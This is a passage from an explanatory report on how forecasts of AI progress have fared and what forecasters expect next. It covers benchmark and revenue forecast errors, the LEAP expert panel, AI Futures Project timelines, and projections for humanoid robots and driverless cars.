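| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
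| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Roughly 700% |

The starting values make the forecasts look slightly better than they were. OpenAI's o3 raised the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, so some respondents knew of higher scores than others did. Measured from 71.7%, the forecast rise on SWE-bench was nearly 1.8 times the actual rise.

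Many of the forecasters had expected SWE-bench scores to follow an S-shaped curve and quickly approach a ceiling of about 90%. The studies of past technologies give little support for using such curves to predict performance, and scores fell short of this forecast too. Epoch could not explain why. It found that 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models it had tested, but no single model solved that many.

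The Cybench error came instead from misjudging what companies would publish. Respondents who gave reasons often thought that companies would hesitate to report high scores, since these would suggest that their models could help hackers.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the three companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth factor of 3.4 to that figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest of the error came from revenue growing 4.8 times in a year, when many respondents had extrapolated growth of two to three times.

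The revenue figures include ordinary chat subscriptions, so they don't measure agents separately. Claude Code's revenue rate of $500 million in September was less than 2% of the three companies' combined rate at the end of the year, though it was growing quickly. The survey had no question about how many people would delegate tasks to AI.

The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

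### Why test scores were easier to predict than effects

Forecasters had more data for predicting benchmark scores. Each new model's score is published, so anyone can extend the trend, and Epoch found that the Cybench forecasts missed partly because some respondents did not do this. Nobody had a comparable record of how public concern about AI responds to progress. Epoch also attributes the weaker forecasts of real-world effects to a lack of good data.

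A test score also depends on fewer decisions than revenue, which depends on prices and the choices of millions of customers. AI companies want high scores on well-known tests, and some employ people to raise them. Once a model can do a task, its developer can report the score the same day. The survey's question about concern was harder still, because respondents could name only one problem as the most important for the United States, and AI was one of many.

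Percentages also have a ceiling, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, while revenue has no upper limit. RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, has a theoretical maximum of about 1.82 on average, but a few respondents forecast higher scores.

Accurate forecasts of test scores are of limited use for predicting whether AI will change someone's work. RE-Bench's problems come with clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Deloitte's forecast about pilots was closer to real use but had a similar limit, because companies that start a pilot may never put it into use.

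### Who did better, sceptics or enthusiasts?

Enthusiasts were more accurate about test scores and software. The survey's respondents were close on most benchmarks and, if anything, too cautious about computer use and hacking. Altman's promise was about a year early for programmers. If Karpathy's ten-year forecast covered only programming, its error was much larger.

Sceptics did better on the everyday use of agents in 2025. Most companies got no further than pilots, personal assistants attracted few users, and Newport's judgement of that year still holds. Companies may still be getting limited value. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, more large companies were scaling agents than a year earlier, but the share of respondents who saw any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%, according to Exame's *Quatro em cada dez projetos de IA autônoma devem ser cancelados* (2026).

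The survey's respondents greatly underestimated revenue. Epoch thinks they were more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else, so sceptics would presumably have underestimated it by more. Respondents also greatly overestimated public concern, and some expected a surge of worry about jobs and safety that did not come in 2025.

Not all of the errors, therefore, came from too much hype. Most of the large ones concerned how people outside the laboratories would respond, such as whether they would buy a subscription, put a pilot into use or worry about AI. Forecasters also tended to generalise from the work they knew best. Karpathy's doubts came partly from work on an unusually intricate program, while people who saw agents succeed at ordinary coding expected them to handle other office work soon.

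Epoch compared respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group gave higher forecasts for the benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

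## What do forecasters expect next?

Forecasters largely agree that agents will keep improving, but they disagree by about 20 years over when AI will be able to do nearly all office work. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks this could happen before 2028, while the median member of a large expert panel expects it around 2050. Robots could be the phase after agents, but forecasts suggest that only a small share of workplaces will have them in 2030.

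### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its method and first results. At launch, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public the same questions.

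Each monthly survey is called a wave. Most questions ask for a number that somebody will publish later, and forecasters give a range as well as a middle estimate. For example, they might name the values that the result has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The institute can therefore score their confidence as well as their accuracy, which was impossible with most of the old forecasts that Muehlhauser reviewed.

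Forecasters expect generative AI to assist a growing share of American work hours. The share was about 4.1% in November 2024. The median expert forecast was 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, while the public's median forecast for 2030 was 10%. According to a prediction market's page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the answer will come from a later edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or from a similar study that an expert panel selects.

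Under Fisher and Pry's formula, a share that grows from 4.1% to 18% in six years would take about 16 years to go from 10% to 90%. That is nearly four times as long as Gartner's executives expected agent deployment to take. The two forecasts are compatible because a company counts as having deployed agents once one department uses them, while the panel was asked about everybody's hours.

The measure is also a poor guide to delegation. A lawyer who spends three hours drafting a contract with a chatbot adds three assisted hours. If she instead spends five minutes handing the contract to an agent and then does something else, she may add only five minutes. A complete shift to agents could therefore lower the share of assisted hours.

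### The panel's forecasts for agents

In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI completes four times in five. At the start of the survey, the best model's horizon was about 1.5 hours. The medians in the first two columns come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last column gives the doubling time at which the horizon would reach eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

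| Group | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 21 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 11 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 55 months |

METR's own trends are much faster. If the horizon doubled every seven months, its average since 2019, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. At the recent pace of about four months, it would do so in February 2027. All three groups therefore expected the trend to slow sharply or thought it had a good chance of breaking.

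On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, so the forecasts for December had almost come true in spring. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about a working week suggests that the eight-hour mark is close. METR's formula gives Astra an 80% horizon of about four hours if success falls slowly with task length (β = 0.6) and ten hours if it falls faster (β = 1).

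The panel was also too cautious about programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

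Another question in that survey may be a better test of delegation. It asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median forecast was the end of 2032 among experts, 2031 among the public and 2033 among superforecasters. Such a company would have to rely on AI or contractors for most of its work, although investors sometimes value a tiny start-up highly before it has done much work.

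The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is later still. The institute defines AGI as a system on sale that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than 90% of professionals, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

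In the newest published wave, from June and July 2026, forecasters predicted what faster AI progress would change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Experts and superforecasters also estimated that, to give up AI for a month, American chatbot users would want about $450 in 2026 and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. That question treated chatbot users as the typical users of AI, and no question in the wave's published highlights measured how much work people delegate to AI.

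### How views moved in nine months

The institute first asked about AI's overall impact in summer 2025 and repeated the question in spring 2026. Forecasters used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised and which runs to 10. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each forecaster gave a probability for every level that AI might reach by 2040, and the institute used these to calculate the forecaster's average level. Someone who gave equal chances to levels 8 and 9 would have an average of 8.5.

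Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Nearly three-quarters of them stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. These changes are small given that METR's longest 50% horizon more than quadrupled over the same period, but a person who already expected agents to improve in 2025 had little reason to change a forecast for 2040.

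The superforecasters changed their forecasts most. In the panel's first three waves, they usually expected less progress than the experts when the two groups differed, but by spring 2026 they gave earlier dates than the experts for both the eight-hour horizon and AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, offers a reason for the change. He scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months.

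Staff at AI companies and other workers also have very different expectations of their own jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, where the study was done. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work, but only 5% of American workers thought this of their own jobs. Both groups could be right, since agents are best at software and Anthropic's staff write a lot of it. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the other adults said that a task took them a quarter of the usual time or less.

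### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute misreported the panel's best-known early result. The first wave described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer on its own. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. In fact, the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose it in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

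A forecast of a candidate's vote share is different from her probability of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Similarly, an expert could be almost certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. After critics including the blogger titotal explained the problem, the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The report now describes the 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

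Critics also objected that the slow scenario was too fast. It included AI that could book a family holiday and do about half of freelance software jobs that take around eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose. A co-author of the report replied that the question's wording, "best matching", covered slower progress too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The correction fixed the error about probability but not this problem with the question.

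The dispute affects the scenario question, not the forecasts of hours, scores or dates. But the full reports are worth checking, because the institute's summaries have drawn a second complaint. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that a blog post about the fifth wave left out important detail on when AI will forecast better than superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

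### The AI Futures Project's return to 2027

The AI Futures Project uses fewer people and more modelling to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which would let a company do better with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

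Its dates moved several times in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's faster trend and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He reduced his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

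That revision shows a weakness in the method, since nobody knows which horizon would be enough. By August, the group preferred to measure uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. They subtract one because an uplift of one means that AI gives no help. If u is today's uplift, d the doubling time in months and 20 the uplift of an automated coder, the wait in months is

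d × log₂(19/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which put the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other values the group discussed. The uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study, and the uplift of 4 and the faster doubling time come from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
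|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

Reasonable inputs therefore give dates two years apart, and the highest uplift depends on people's estimates of their own productivity.

On 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's previous median for the superhuman researcher had been around 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

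The group used AI's 80% share of the speed-up METR had measured to calculate that AI's help alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Several methods of extrapolating from the new figure gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

This is a large change to base mainly on one estimate. When other companies' models are included, METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4, and the same arithmetic gives an effect of 1.3 instead of 1.7. The group said it published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that its explanation of why its model had been wrong was highly preliminary. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

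The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of the expert panel, in which the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. Such a restriction could delay customers' access without stopping a company from using the system for its own research.

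### Patel, Erdil and the assumption between them

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, also changed his mind in November. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, quotes him as saying that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away", and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

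The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The short forecasts differ from the long ones mainly in assuming that AI able to do AI research will soon learn to do everything else. The AI Futures Project allows only months for this, and Patel allows a few years. If the assumption is wrong, AI could write most of the world's software by 2028 and still be unable to run a sales department in 2035.

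The best evidence for the assumption is that agents have improved at many kinds of task at once. The evidence against it is that they do much better on work that a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's. An agent with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore have a horizon of 200 hours on easily checked software tasks, but only three to five hours on typical tasks inside AI companies.

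The same gap explains why both sides can cite evidence from 2026. Rapid progress in mathematics and code is weaker evidence about law or management, where no computer can check the result. But much AI research consists of code and experiments with measurable results, so a superhuman AI researcher is a more plausible forecast for 2027 than the automation of all white-collar work.

### Are robots the phase after agents?

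Jensen Huang usually places physical AI after agents in his keynotes, and investors have acted on similar expectations. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that annual shipments of humanoid robots will rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. The bank estimates that the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Funding for humanoid robots rose from $0.7 billion in 2018 to $4.3 billion in 2025.

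Progress in language models also helps robots. The robot maker Figure has connected its machines to OpenAI's models, according to Epoch AI's assessment of what autonomous robots could do in 2026. Elon Musk has described his company's language model, Grok, as the future "orchestration layer" for Tesla's Optimus robots. A robot could use a language model to work out what to do and another system to move its hands.

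But Epoch AI points out that most industrial robots in use today follow scripts or a human operator. A professional forecaster quoted on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* page considers humanoids experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy and have poor perception and dexterity. Another forecaster quoted there expects real effects on these jobs in the near term.

Production would limit how quickly robots spread even if they worked well. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the premise that a company can copy software almost at once but has to build each robot. Bank of America forecasts that manufacturers will ship about 2.4 million humanoids between 2026 and 2030. If all of them went to the United States and each did one person's work, they could fill about a third of the roughly seven million American jobs covered by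 the Metaculus page.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who reviews his own dated forecasts every year, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, doubts that growth will be quick. After a Waymo car left him at the wrong place, despite more than 20 minutes with customer support, he wrote that expanding a service is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying its first few dozen customers. Waymo's history supports his view better than one bad ride does, since the company needed years to grow from its first public service to half a million rides a week. Stanford (2026) lists other obstacles that better AI would not remove, including safety rules, the cost of hardware and whether people accept the machines.

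Driverless cars are the form of physical AI closest to wide use. In late 2024 they accounted for about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected 20% by the end of 2030, the public 12% and superforecasters 8%. Even 8% would be a 30-fold increase in six years. Widespread use of driverless taxis by 2030 is therefore much more likely than widespread use of humanoids that can do most manual work, and neither would stop people from using agents on their computers.

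### Four forecasts to check

These forecasts are still open, and their results will bear on whether generative AI is a phase.

- A superhuman AI researcher exists by 31 December 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. If so, the change from chatbots to agents is clearly more than a change of label. Such a system could also design a successor to language models, so replacement of the technology would become more likely. If the forecast fails, a shift in main use could still continue at the pace at which firms adopt agents.
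- An AI has an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 31 December 2028, the superforecasters' median year. Success by a language model would weaken the case for replacement and make it practical to delegate a day's checkable work. Failure would suggest that reliability is holding agents back, and would support LeCun's argument for a different design.
- Generative AI assists 18% of American work hours in 2030, the experts' median. A much higher figure would show that people had not abandoned generative models. A low one would be ambiguous, because people might be using AI less or delegating so much that they no longer spend hours with it. Only a count of delegated tasks could tell whether the main use had shifted.
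- Manufacturers ship 1.2 million humanoid robots in 2030, as Bank of America forecasts. If the robots do useful work without scripts or remote operators, the main use of AI will have begun to spread beyond the screen. If language models still direct them, generative AI will remain part of the technology, but if world models do, the case for replacement will be stronger. Shipments far below the forecast would suggest that physical AI was still mostly a label outside vehicles and factories.
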